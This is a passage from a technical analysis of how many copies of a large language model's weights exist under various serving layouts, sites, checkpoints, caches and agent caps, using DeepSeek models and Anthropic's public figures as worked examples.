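| Accelerators in the replica | Routed experts per layer on each | Weights on each | Total in the replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 99 GB | 790 GB |
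| 16 | 16 | 58 GB | 930 GB |
| 32 | 9 | 40 GB | 1,280 GB |
| 144 | 2 | 22 GB | 3,200 GB |

The row for 16 accelerators is close to the analysis in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, which calculates that reading the weights takes 14.7 ms per step on H20 accelerators. At the H20's 4 TB a second, that corresponds to 59 GB.

The largest replica holds nearly five times as much weight data as the model contains, but it still counts as one copy of the weights. Most of the excess comes from storing the same 17 GB 144 times. The total accelerator memory filled with weights is therefore a poor guide to the number of copies.

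Some cases are borderline. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) mentions an experiment in which each of 32 accelerators would hold, for example, 16 experts per layer but use only nine in any one step. The group would have 512 places per layer, enough to hold every expert twice, so it could contain two complete sets of experts while working as one replica.

The arrangement can change while the model is running. vLLM's load balancer periodically computes a better placement for the experts and moves their weights between accelerators. In a group that spans several machines, weights can therefore cross the internal network during normal operation.

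### Separate groups for reading prompts and generating text

Reading a prompt requires far more arithmetic than a step of text generation, because the accelerators process thousands of tokens at once. If one replica does both, each new prompt interrupts the replies in progress. The problem is worse with expert parallelism, since one long prompt can hold up every accelerator in the group.

Many large services therefore use separate groups of machines for the two jobs, an approach that vLLM credits to a 2024 paper called DistServe. The 2025 LMSYS account describes the steps:

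1. A prompt server and a generation server establish a connection for the request.
2. The generation server reserves memory for the sequence's cache.
3. The prompt server processes the prompt and sends the resulting cache across.
4. The generation server writes the reply, one token after another.

Only the cache moves between the groups. Both jobs use every layer of the model, so a service arranged this way has at least two copies of the weights.

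Prompt and generation groups can use different hardware and layouts. LMSYS runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt groups on H20 accelerators with 96 GB of memory and its generation groups on the 141 GB version, because a generation server has to keep every active sequence's cache until the reply is finished. A machine with eight 96 GB accelerators has 768 GB, too little for the model's weights, which take up about 800 GB, so even the smallest prompt group has two machines.

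The balance between prompt and generation replicas depends on the workload. *SLO-Aware Compute Resource Allocation for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) gives an example in which requests average 6,144 input tokens and 512 output tokens, and the target is 5 million tokens a minute. That is about 76,900 input and 6,400 output tokens a second. A prompt replica could read 28,300 tokens a second, or about 25,000 after allowing 100 ms for each cache transfer. A generation replica could write about 1,700 tokens a second at the required speed.

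prompt replicas = 76,900 / 25,000 = 3.1

generation replicas = 6,400 / 1,700 = 3.8

The paper's final setup has three and four replicas, which falls slightly short of the target. Its figures for throughput per machine imply that each replica occupies one machine, so the service has seven machines and seven copies of the weights.

A larger service can have fewer copies. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a production setup with 16 servers. Eight of them form four prompt groups of two servers each, and the other eight form a single generation group. Each group holds one copy of the weights, so the 16 servers hold five copies.

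### The DeepSeek service

DeepSeek's own service in 2025 is probably the best-documented large deployment. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how the company ran DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on Nvidia H800 accelerators, which have 80 GB of memory each. Two machines with these accelerators would have been enough for one copy, but DeepSeek used four machines for each group that processed prompts and 18 for each group that generated responses.

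| | Prompt group | Generation group |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 4 | 18 |
| Accelerators | 32 | 144 |
| Tokens per second per machine | 73,700 input | 14,800 output |
| Tokens per second per group | 294,800 input | 266,400 output |

The input figure includes tokens whose results were already cached, which made up 56.3% of the total. Excluding those, each prompt machine processed about 32,200 tokens a second. The output figure comes from the LMSYS comparison, which also gives the average length of text in the generation service as 4,989 tokens.

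The number of replies that one generation group can write at once follows from its total output:

simultaneous replies = output tokens per second / tokens per second for each reply

If each reply is written at 20 tokens a second, one generation group could write about 13,300 replies at once from a single copy of the weights. This estimate seems realistic, because in a test that DeepSeek published, each accelerator handled 128 sequences and each machine produced 18,598 tokens a second, or about 18 tokens a second per sequence.

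Now suppose a service with these groups is writing 90,000 replies at once, each at 20 tokens a second, and receives four input tokens for every output token. (These three numbers are assumptions, while the rates per machine are DeepSeek's.) It has to generate 1.8 million tokens a second:

generation groups = 1,800,000 / 266,400 = 6.8, rounded up to 7

It also receives 7.2 million input tokens a second:

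prompt groups = 7,200,000 / 294,800 = 24.4, rounded up to 25

The service needs 32 weight copies on 226 machines, or one copy for about every 2,800 replies. The prompt groups account for most of the copies but fewer than half of the machines. If the ratio of input to output were twelve to one, as in the sizing example above, the service would need 74 prompt groups, and the number of generation groups would stay at seven. A different share of cached input would also change the result.

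In a generation group with 22 GB of weights on each accelerator, about 50 GB per accelerator is left for caches. That is enough for seven sequences of 100,000 tokens per accelerator, or about 1,000 across the group. The same group could instead hold 13,300 short chats.

The group could still hold all 410 active sequences of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example. On single-machine replicas with H200s, those sequences needed nine copies on nine machines. Here they would need one copy on 18 machines, plus at least one prompt group. This comparison considers only memory, and the speeds would differ, but an operator can reduce the number of copies by using larger groups, even if the total number of machines rises.

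### Layouts in 2026

In the DeepSeek-V4-Pro deployment that LMSYS described in August 2026, separate groups of machines process prompts and generate text. Prompt groups have two machines for shorter inputs and four for longer ones. For generation, LMSYS recommends groups of two machines where low latency matters and four for high throughput with long texts. An operator that wanted one group of each kind would need four copies of the weights on 12 machines, even with very few users.

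DeepSeek itself began phasing out V4-Pro in September 2026. Since September 14, it has sent V4-Pro requests to the smaller V4.1-Flash, and it plans to continue until it releases V4.1-Pro.

The smaller models need much less hardware. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide to running a model with 284 billion parameters, includes a layout that puts one replica on four B200s. Another layout puts three copies on 12 B200s, the equivalent of one and a half machines, with two groups of four accelerators for processing prompts and one group of four for generation. A command in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* restricts the generation server to the last four accelerators of a machine, presumably so that a prompt server can use the other four, in which case the machine would hold two complete copies.

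For V4.1-Flash, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists a tested layout in which four accelerators of Nvidia's GB200 type hold the whole model. DeepSeek prefers something far larger. In October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its own service. According to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*, the smallest efficient layout has 128 accelerators, with 64 for reading prompts and 64 for generating text. (Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils open-source tool to cut AI operating costs for businesses*, notes that nobody had independently tested the efficiency gains.)

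If each set of 64 accelerators holds one copy of the weights, the 128 accelerators hold two copies. If an operator instead divided them into sets of four, there would be 32 copies. An outsider who knew the model and the exact number of accelerators could therefore still be wrong about the number of copies by a factor of 16.

DeepSeek also reported that one of its clusters processes 155 trillion tokens a day. Converting that figure into a number of copies requires knowing how many tokens each group processes.

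### What one machine holds

The table lists what one machine's accelerators hold in each layout. The share counts each weight once, even if several accelerators in the machine hold it.

| Layout | Machines per weight copy | What one machine holds | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two replicas of four accelerators each | 1/2 | Two full copies | 100% |
| One replica on eight accelerators | 1 | A full copy | 100% |
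| Tensor parallelism over two machines | 2 | Half of every layer | About 50% |
| Pipeline parallelism over two machines | 2 | Half of the layers, each complete | About 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 prompt group | 4 | At most 72 of the 256 routed experts per layer, and all other weights | At most 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 generation group | 18 | At most 16 of the 256 routed experts per layer, and all other weights | At most 9% |

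The percentages for the DeepSeek groups use the same assumptions as the table of duplicated weights. They are upper limits because some places contain extra copies of heavily used experts.

A machine can also hold fragments of several copies. For example, an operator could spread two replicas over the same pair of machines, with each replica using four accelerators in each machine. Each machine would then have half of one copy and half of another. If they were the same half, someone with access to one machine would still have only half of the model. (Whether fragments actually hinder a thief depends on more than the layout, and a later section deals with this.)

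These figures cover only the accelerators' memory. LMSYS's serving software can preload weights from disk into a server's ordinary memory to rearrange the experts faster. Since any expert may have to move to any machine, every machine might need access to all of them. A machine in an 18-machine group might have 9% of the model on its accelerators and the entire model in ordinary memory or on disk.

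## How many sites and stored copies there are

Developers usually spread their replicas over several sites. Each site adds copies of the weights, as do training, research and backups, and the number of these copies has little to do with the number of agents.

### Why developers use several sites

Electricity is probably the main reason developers use many sites. The power available to one campus is limited, so a fast-growing developer takes capacity wherever it is available soonest. When Anthropic (2025) announced new data centres in Texas and New York, it said it chose Fluidstack as its partner for "rapid delivery of gigawatts of power". Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* cites Reuters reports of two later deals, for about 350 MW in Nueces County, Texas, and about 460 MW in West Virginia.

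Training faces the same limit. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that training one model across several data centres gets around the power and cooling constraints of a single one and lets the work continue after a failure at one of them. Microsoft, for example, links its sites with dedicated optical fibre for this purpose.

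In-house agents need far less computing capacity than customers and training do. Based on the Artificial Analysis test, 1,000 agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fit on one GB300 rack, which draws roughly 0.15 MW. A 350 MW site could power more than 2,000 such racks. Most of the pressure to expand therefore comes from customers and training, and a developer could probably keep an internal model at one site.

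Another reason is that developers buy computing from several companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic gets capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and its own software decides which work runs on which of four kinds of chip. This lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. According to the prospectus, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also competitors and could put their own computing needs first. Anthropic can move work to another supplier quickly only if the weights are already there, so being able to switch probably requires extra copies.

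Some customers also require their data to stay in a particular country or region, so a replica on another continent can't process it. Anthropic says its latest agreement with Amazon includes more capacity for running Claude in Asia and Europe.

Distance from a replica matters less for agents than for people. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip to a replica 6,000 km away takes at least 60 ms. Someone talking to a voice assistant might notice that delay. The coding agents in the *TraceLab* logs took 28.3 seconds per step on average, so an extra 60 ms per step would slow them by about 0.2%.

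### The minimum at each site

A site that serves a model needs at least one replica, however few agents use it. Most operators would want a spare as well, to cover faults and software updates, and a stored file from which to load them both. So

copies at a site = replicas for its share of the agents (at least 1) + spares + stored files

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 41% of agents are active and one replica can handle 48 long sequences. Each site has one spare and one stored file, and the developer divides the agents evenly.

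| Sites | Weight copies for 1,000 agents | For 500 agents | For 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| 9 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Halving the number of agents removes four of the eleven copies if there is one site, but none if there are nine, because each of the nine already holds the minimum of three copies. Closing one of the nine sites would remove its three copies.

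A local spare doesn't help if the whole site loses power, so the remaining sites need enough replicas to take over its work. With two sites, each must be able to handle all 410 active sequences, which takes nine replicas per site, or 18 in total. With ten sites, one replica at each is enough, since any nine of them can handle 432 sequences. If each site also has one stored file, both arrangements have 20 copies of the weights.

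The minimum is higher for an operator that reads prompts and generates text on separate groups of machines, because each site needs at least two working copies. In DeepSeek's 2025 layout, the smallest complete site would have one group of four machines and one of 18. An operator that uses such large groups has good reason to run few sites.

### Where Claude runs

Anthropic has published more about its hardware than most developers, although it rarely names individual facilities. By 2026, customers could also get Claude through Microsoft's cloud service. Anthropic said it used Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and that using several kinds of chips brought better performance and "greater resilience". The prospectus also lists AMD's GPUs.

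The largest known installation is Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic to use Google Cloud TPUs as it diversifies capacity* quotes Anthropic as saying that the project spans several US data centres. Semafor names three states, citing an unnamed source, and reports that Claude runs on a million of Amazon's chips there.

| Place | What is public |
|---|---|
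| Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi | Project Rainier, according to Semafor's source |
| Texas and New York | Fluidstack data centres, which Anthropic expected to open during 2026 |
| Nueces County, Texas | About 350 MW through the cloud company Lambda |
| West Virginia | About 460 MW through the cloud company Nscale |
| Asia and Europe | More capacity through Amazon, with no countries named |

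This suggests that Claude weights are, or soon will be, at half a dozen sites or more. But a leased site may not be running yet, and the table doesn't list which models each site holds. Anthropic could have its public models at all of these sites and its strongest unreleased model at only one.

The cloud companies' lists of regions show where customers can send calls to a model, but the weights may be somewhere else. A region is a named area, such as Frankfurt or northern Virginia, that usually contains several data centres. Guo and Tomlinson describe a gateway that receives requests and routes them to suitable servers, and a gateway doesn't need any weights. With Amazon's "cross-region inference", for instance, a call that arrives in one region may be processed in another.

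A provider that lists 20 regions for a model could have the weights in only five facilities, if most regions forward their calls elsewhere, or in 40, if each region has replicas in two buildings. A promise to process data only within a certain region is stronger evidence of a working copy there, because the provider can't keep the promise without one. It still doesn't show how many buildings in the region hold copies. Models used only inside the company won't appear on any public list.

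### Copies that serve no agents

The table lists the main kinds of copies of the weights outside the serving system. The lifetimes are rough estimates of common practice, since developers rarely publish them.

| Copy | What creates it | How long it lasts | Does it depend on the number of agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Training software, at regular intervals | Hours or days for most, years for a few | No |
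| Master file | The end of a training run | At least as long as the model is in use | No |
| Cache on disk or in ordinary memory | Loading a replica | On disk, until something deletes it; in memory, until a restart at the latest | Partly, through the number of machines that have served |
| Replica for reinforcement learning | A training run | Days to months | Only if the count of agents includes training attempts |
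| Evaluation or interpretability system | A test or experiment | Hours to weeks | Indirectly, if agents start the experiments |
| Backup | A backup schedule | Months or years | No |
| Reduced-precision or fine-tuned variant | Conversion or further training | As long as the variant is in use | No |

#### Checkpoints and the model in training

A model's weights are worth stealing even before any agent runs on them. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft of weights and other intellectual property.

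During training, the accelerators hold at least one working copy, and the software regularly saves a checkpoint so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. A standard approximation for the best interval between checkpoints is

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint takes two minutes, the best interval between saves is about 76 minutes with one failure a day and 15 minutes with one an hour. A 60-day run would then produce roughly 1,100 to 5,600 checkpoints.

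Few operators would keep every checkpoint. A checkpoint used to resume training normally stores two running averages for each weight as well as the weight itself. At 32 bits per number, a checkpoint of a model with 671 billion parameters takes up about 8 TB, twelve times the size of the 8-bit version used to serve users. An operator might keep the last few checkpoints, plus one a day for later analysis, which would leave more than 60 at the end of the run. The early ones contain a half-trained model, but the last few are probably almost as valuable as the finished model.

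Semafor reports that most of Project Rainier's chips run models for users, and that Anthropic uses some of them for training in the evening and pauses that training during the day, when demand rises. The software presumably has to save the state of the run before it frees the chips each morning, which would create another checkpoint.

#### Master files and backups

The finished model goes into a master file. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so retiring a model doesn't necessarily delete its last copy.

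Backups add to the total, and a storage system may also make copies of its own. Many keep each file on three drives in different machines, or split it into fragments with enough redundancy to rebuild it if a few are lost. This counts as one stored copy here, because a thief who has permission to read the file gets the same data either way. (Someone who steals the drives is in a different position.)

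#### Caches

Guo and Tomlinson describe layers of storage, from large, cheap object storage to fast drives inside each server. A weight file may pass through several layers before it reaches the accelerators, and a copy can remain in each.

Operators keep copies of a model's weights on or near their servers to save loading time. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 GB. Loading them takes nine minutes over a network connection that carries 1.25 GB a second, and about a minute and a half from a local drive that reads 7 GB a second. If the weights are already in the server's ordinary memory and each of the eight accelerators can receive 50 GB a second, loading takes less than two seconds. An operator that wants to add replicas quickly will therefore want complete copies close to machines that aren't serving anyone yet.

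#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Replicas of the model make the attempts, often on different accelerators from those that adjust the weights. The replicas receive new weights after each round or every few rounds, so their copies of the weights keep changing until the run ends.

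The earlier formula gives the number of replicas. Suppose a run makes 4,096 attempts at agent tasks in parallel, with the same 41% active and 48 sequences per replica:

replicas = 4,096 × 0.41 / 48 = 35

The 35 copies are almost four times as many as the nine replicas for the developer's 1,000 working agents. Each attempt also counts as an agent instance. A headline figure for the number of agents may well leave out these attempts, and a cap that also left them out would have no effect on the 35 copies.

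A single training run can cover several sites. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, gives a speculative example in which sites train separately and exchange their updates once a day on physical media. Each site would need its own copy of the model.

#### Evaluation and interpretability

Many evaluations only involve sending the model questions, so they can use a replica that also serves other users. They need a separate copy if the version under test isn't in service yet, or if the testers want to change its weights. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside the model, usually needs a separate copy too, because ordinary serving software doesn't expose the intermediate results. Thiergart and colleagues list interpretability research, along with training, fine-tuning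 and serving, among the jobs that require direct access to the weights.

The number of agents can indirectly affect the number of copies. If agents do a growing share of the research, more agents may start more experiments, and some experiments load the weights again. Thiergart and colleagues would run the agents' experiments outside the weight enclaves, the isolated areas where systems with direct access to protected weights operate. An agent could then still call the protected model but not load another copy of it.

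#### Variants

One model often exists in several versions. An operator may store 8-bit and 4-bit weights, versions with different fine-tuning, and files arranged for different chips. Three fine-tuned versions at two levels of precision make six files, and keeping all six at each of three sites makes 18. Each file contains a complete model, although the 4-bit ones may perform slightly worse.

Some fine-tuning methods instead train a small add-on, often less than 1% of the size of the model, and leave the original weights unchanged. A hundred of these add-ons can share one copy of the weights. Someone who stole only the add-ons couldn't run the model.

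### What automatic scaling leaves behind

Demand changes over the day, so many operators use software to adjust the number of replicas. When queues grow, the software picks a free machine, copies the weight file to its drive, loads the weights into the accelerators and sets the router to send calls there. When demand falls, the router stops sending calls, the machine finishes its current replies, and the serving program ends.

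The weights can remain in three places after the program stops. The file usually stays on the drive until something deletes it. The operating system may keep recently read parts of the file in ordinary memory, and some serving software moves the weights there. For example, vLLM has a "sleep mode" that can do this so that a replica restarts faster. The accelerators' memory becomes available for other work, but the system may not have erased it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that on shared hardware, a later user may be able to read what an earlier task left there.

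Files on drives can build up quickly. Suppose the developer has a pool of 30 machines, each large enough for one replica, and its software picks nine at random every morning. If nothing deletes the files, the expected number of machines with a complete copy after d days is

30 × (1 − (1 − 9/30)^d)

This gives nine machines with a copy after one day and about 28 after a week. Halving the number of agents would reduce the daily replicas to five, but 22 machines would still have a copy after a week, and practically all 30 after a month. In this case the size of the pool determines the number of copies, and a cap on agents only delays their accumulation.

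Splitting the model doesn't necessarily prevent this. If two machines share each replica, each may need to store only half of the layers. But if the software assigns a machine one of the halves at random each day it serves and never deletes the old ones, the machine has a 94% chance of having both after five days of service.

Serving records won't reveal leftover copies, because they cover only replicas that are running. A better source is the storage system's log of which machines have read the weight file:

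possible leftover copies = machines that have read the file − machines still serving − machines with confirmed deletion

Guo and Tomlinson recommend keeping a history of access to models, which would supply the first of these numbers. This log can miss copies because some systems speed up loading by sending weights directly from one machine to another. Searching the drives for files with the right size or digital fingerprint would find those copies. A leftover encrypted file is a usable copy of the weights only if the machine can still get the key.

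## A worked count for 30,000 agents, with and without a cap

Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents gives the calculation a realistic scale. It comes from the company's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post proposes three measures for the public to follow: how much of AI research and development AI does itself, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. None of these is a count of weight copies. A news report by Aditya Soni on KSL.com describes the agents as doing research and engineering work but doesn't name the models they used. Some may well have been running on smaller models than others.

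The calculation assumes that all 30,000 agents use one model. Anthropic's models are closed, so the calculation uses DeepSeek-V3 instead, which has 671 billion parameters at 8 bits each. It also assumes that half the agents are active at any moment, which makes 15,000 active sequences, each with 100,000 tokens of text.

### Two layouts on the same machines

Both layouts use machines with eight 141 GB accelerators, and 90% of their memory is usable. In one layout, each machine runs one replica. In the other, each replica spans 18 machines, as DeepSeek's own generation groups do.

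In both cases, each accelerator handles its own sequences and has its own copy of all the weights outside the routed experts. On a single machine, the weights take up 790 GB and leave 225 GB, enough for 32 caches of 7.03 GB. The figure of 48 in the earlier examples was for a machine that stored every weight only once. In the 18-machine group, each accelerator holds 22 GB of weights and has about 105 GB left, enough for 14 caches, or 2,016 across the group.

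one-machine replicas = 15,000 / 32 = 468.75, rounded up to 469

18-machine replicas = 15,000 / 2,016 = 7.4, rounded up to 8

The table adds one spare replica and one stored file, with everything at a single site.

| | One-machine replicas | 18-machine replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Active sequences | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Sequences per replica | 32 | 2,016 |
| Replicas in use | 469 | 8 |
| Spare replicas | 1 | 1 |
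| Machines | 470 | 162 |
| Stored files | 1 | 1 |
| Full copies of the weights | 471 | 10 |

The same agents, running the same model on the same type of machine, need either 471 copies or 10, depending on the layout. The one-machine layout would still need 313 copies under the more generous assumption of 48 sequences per machine.

The larger groups also need only about a third as many machines. Weights fill 78% of the usable memory in a one-machine replica but only about 17% on an accelerator in the 18-machine group, which leaves much more room for caches. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, processing prompts separately from generation and spreading experts widely can considerably improve performance per dollar. A developer with this many agents therefore has a financial reason to choose the layout with few copies, even if it isn't concerned about theft.

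Both counts assume that the operator moves the caches of the 15,000 waiting agents, about 105 TB in total, from accelerator memory to ordinary memory or disks.

### Checking the count against speed

A replica with room for 2,016 sequences might still be too slow to serve them. A reasonable target is 20 tokens a second for each agent, since DeepSeek's service averaged 20–22 in early 2025, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). At that rate, the 15,000 active sequences would need 300,000 tokens a second in total, or 640 per machine in the one-machine layout and about 2,100 per machine in the other.

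Memory bandwidth allows this. When the accelerators' memory is nearly full, as it is in both layouts, bandwidth limits each agent to 38 to 40 tokens a second.

Arithmetic is a tighter limit. Zhao and colleagues note that with long texts, attention calculations usually take up most of the time. In DeepSeek-V3, comparing one new token with 100,000 earlier ones takes about 1.7 trillion operations across all the layers, so an accelerator with 14 sequences does 24 trillion operations per step. At two thirds of its peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second, each step takes 36 ms, which limits each agent to at most 27 tokens a second. The 18-machine groups would narrowly meet the target.

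Published measurements are compatible with this. vLLM reports a sustained 2,200 tokens a second per H200 in multi-machine deployments, or 17,600 per machine, which is about eight times the required rate, but those tests probably used much shorter texts. LMSYS ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on two-machine groups at 4,670 tokens a second per machine, with each sequence gaining a token every 27.4 ms. This implies 128 sequences per machine, slightly more than the 112 in the 18-machine layout, although V4-Pro needs less cache for long texts than V3.

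Prompt processing changes the count more. The coding agents in the *TraceLab* logs spent 11.5 seconds per step waiting for the model. If that is half of each step, a step lasts 23 seconds, and 30,000 agents make about 1,300 calls a second. Each call adds roughly 1,200 tokens of new text, for a total of about 1.6 million tokens a second. DeepSeek's four-machine groups for processing prompts could each handle about 129,000 uncached tokens a second, so the developer would need 13 groups.

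But DeepSeek measured that rate on a service whose texts averaged around 5,000 tokens. With 100,000 tokens of history, each new token takes about six times as much arithmetic, and the number of prompt groups rises from 13 to around 70, which occupy 280 machines. The 18-machine layout would then have about 80 copies in total instead of 10. If the developer with one-machine replicas also used separate machines for prompts, it would have around 750 copies.

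The gap between the layouts therefore shrinks from a factor of 47 to a factor of about nine. An operator could widen it again by also using 18 machines for each prompt group, which would cut the 70 prompt copies to 16. These prompt figures are rough. The tables below leave out prompt groups, but their number rises and falls with the number of calls in much the same way.

### How sensitive the count is

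With 5,000-token texts, memory is barely a constraint. One machine has room for 640 sequences, so 24 replicas would be enough for all 15,000, and a single 18-machine group could hold them with space left over.

Generation speed is now the limit, because with 24 replicas each machine would have to generate 12,500 tokens a second. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 per machine for DeepSeek-R1 with 4,096-token inputs. At that rate the developer needs 53 replicas. That number is probably too high, because the tests used Nvidia's H20, which has only about 15% of the H800's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. At DeepSeek's measured rate, an 18-machine group generates 266,400 tokens a second, a little less than the required 300,000, so the developer needs two groups.

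DeepSeek's own service produced 168 billion output tokens in one day in February 2025, using an average of 226.75 machines, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). At about 21 tokens a second per reply, that is about 93,000 replies at once, or around 400 per machine, counting the machines that read prompts. At that rate, 15,000 short sequences would need fewer than 40 machines.

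The next table changes one assumption at a time and counts only the replicas in use.

| Change | One-machine replicas | 18-machine replicas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 8 |
| 14% of agents active instead of 50% | 132 | 3 |
| Waiting agents' caches stay in accelerator memory | 938 | 15 |
| Expert weights stored at 4 bits | 209 | 7 |
| 5,000-token texts, by memory alone | 24 | 1 |
| 5,000-token texts, at measured speeds | 53 | 2 |
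| Four sites, each with a quarter of the agents | 472 | 8 |

The 14% comes from another figure in the same announcement. Anthropic screens every action its agents take, and Soni reports more than a billion screening decisions in August. If all of them were about the 30,000 agents on the main platform, each agent acted about once every 80 seconds. With 11.5 seconds of model time per action, agents would be waiting for the model only 14% of the time.

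This suggests that half is more likely to be too high than too low, but the evidence is weak. The billion may cover other agents too, or Anthropic's models may think for much longer between actions than the models in the logs.

Using several sites barely changes the number of replicas, but each site has its own spare and stored file. With four sites, the one-machine layout goes from 471 full copies to 480, and the 18-machine layout goes from 10 to 16. With short texts, the 18-machine layout goes from four copies to 12, because every site needs a working group even though two groups could handle the whole load.

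Faster accelerators don't remove the memory limit. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 tokens a second per accelerator with 2,000-token inputs, 2.7 times the rate of an H100. At that speed, one rack of 72 accelerators could generate 546,000 tokens a second, far more than the 15,000 sequences need. But a GB200 accelerator has 186 GB of memory, which is enough for its share of the weights and only 19 caches for 100,000-token texts, so a rack holds 1,368 sequences. To hold all 15,000, the developer would need 11 racks, each with its own copy of the weights.

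### What a cap removes

The table shows the smallest number of copies and machines that would still serve everyone if a rule capped the developer at 15,000 agents, or at 3,000. The counts are for 100,000-token texts, with one spare and one stored file per site.

| Layout | 30,000 agents | 15,000 agents | 3,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-machine replicas, one site | 471 copies, 470 machines | 237 copies, 236 machines | 49 copies, 48 machines |
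| One-machine replicas, four sites | 480 copies, 476 machines | 244 copies, 240 machines | 56 copies, 52 machines |
| 18-machine replicas, one site | 10 copies, 162 machines | 6 copies, 90 machines | 3 copies, 36 machines |
| 18-machine replicas, four sites | 16 copies, 216 machines | 12 copies, 144 machines | 12 copies, 144 machines |

The table applies only if the developer retires and wipes replicas. With one-machine replicas, the number of copies then falls almost in proportion to the number of agents. Halving the number of agents means taking 234 machines out of service and deleting the weights from their accelerators, ordinary memory and drives.

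Operators routinely take replicas out of service, but not to reduce the number of copies. DeepSeek used 278 machines for its service at the busiest time of that February day. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* explains that the company gives some of them to research and training at night. Those jobs may load the same weights again or leave the old files in place. A developer under a cap would probably find similar uses for 234 spare machines.

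If the replicas stay loaded, the developer still has 471 copies, or 10, and each replica is less busy. The developer might prefer this because it can respond to a sudden rise in demand without reloading anything. If customers use the same replicas, their requests may also fill the places that the capped agents leave free, in which case there are no idle replicas to retire.

The remaining agents also get faster. In the 18-machine layout, most of what an accelerator reads in each generation step is cache. With seven sequences per accelerator instead of 14, the reading time falls from 25 to 15 ms. If generation speeds up by the same factor and the tools take as long as before, a 23-second agent step shrinks to about 18 seconds. Half the agents would then do around 63% of the original work. On one-machine replicas, the agents would speed up much less because reading the weights takes most of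 the time.

With 18-machine replicas at four sites, a cap of 15,000 agents leaves each site with one working group, which is the minimum, so lowering the cap to 3,000 removes nothing more. If the developer moved all 3,000 agents to one site and wiped the other three, it would have three copies instead of 12.

The layout of the replicas can affect the number of copies more than the cap does. A developer running 30,000 agents on 18-machine replicas at one site has 10 copies of the weights. If a cap cut it to 3,000 agents and it switched to one-machine replicas, perhaps because smaller groups are simpler to run, it would have 49 copies.

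### How longer texts and more calls offset a cap

A cap on agents doesn't limit how much each agent uses the model. Suppose the developer halves its agents, but the remaining ones work with texts twice as long. The number of active sequences falls to 7,500, and each now needs 14 GB of cache. A one-machine replica can hold 16 of them and an 18-machine replica 1,008:

7,500 / 16 = 468.75, rounded up to 469

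7,500 / 1,008 = 7.4, rounded up to 8

These are the same numbers as before the cap. (DeepSeek-V3 itself can't read 200,000 tokens, so this requires a model with a longer limit. Such models exist: LMSYS processed a million-token prompt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 43.7 seconds.)

Texts may get longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code was working autonomously for longer, and an agent that runs longer builds up a longer history unless its harness shortens it. A longer run doesn't by itself add active sequences, because a cap on the number of agents running at once still applies.

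More calls per agent have the same effect as more agents. In the base case, each agent has half an active sequence on average. If the developer runs 15,000 agents instead of 30,000, and each makes enough parallel calls to average one active sequence, there are still 15,000 active sequences. Faster tools also raise the average, but an agent that makes one call at a time can't average more than one active sequence, however fast its tools are.

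Subagents have no such limit. If a cap of 3,000 didn't count subagents, each agent could direct nine of them, and the developer would have 30,000 working agents and need as many replicas as before. A rule that counted subagents would prevent this.

A developer could also keep all 30,000 agents and run fewer copies by shortening each agent's history. If the harness kept every history below 50,000 tokens, the one-machine layout would need 235 replicas instead of 469, the same number as after halving the agents. The agents might do somewhat worse on long tasks.

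### Passing most of the work to a weaker model

Instead of stopping agents, the developer could give 90% of the work to a weaker model and keep the strongest one for the hardest tasks. If 3,000 agents stay on the strongest model, it has 1,500 active sequences and needs either 47 one-machine replicas or a single 18-machine group. With a spare and a stored file, the total is 49 copies in the first case or 3 in the second, the same as under a cap of 3,000 agents. As with the cap, the number of copies falls only if the developer wipes the replicas it no longer needs.

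The weaker model now has 13,500 active sequences, and its weights need a count of their own. Take Qwen-2.5 72B as a stand-in. At 8 bits its weights take up only 72 GB, about a ninth as much as DeepSeek-V3's. But Zhao and colleagues give its cache as 327.68 KB per token, nearly five times as much as DeepSeek-V3's, so a 100,000-token text needs 32.8 GB. One machine has room for 28 such texts after loading the weights:

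weaker-model replicas = 13,500 / 28 = 482.1, rounded up to 483

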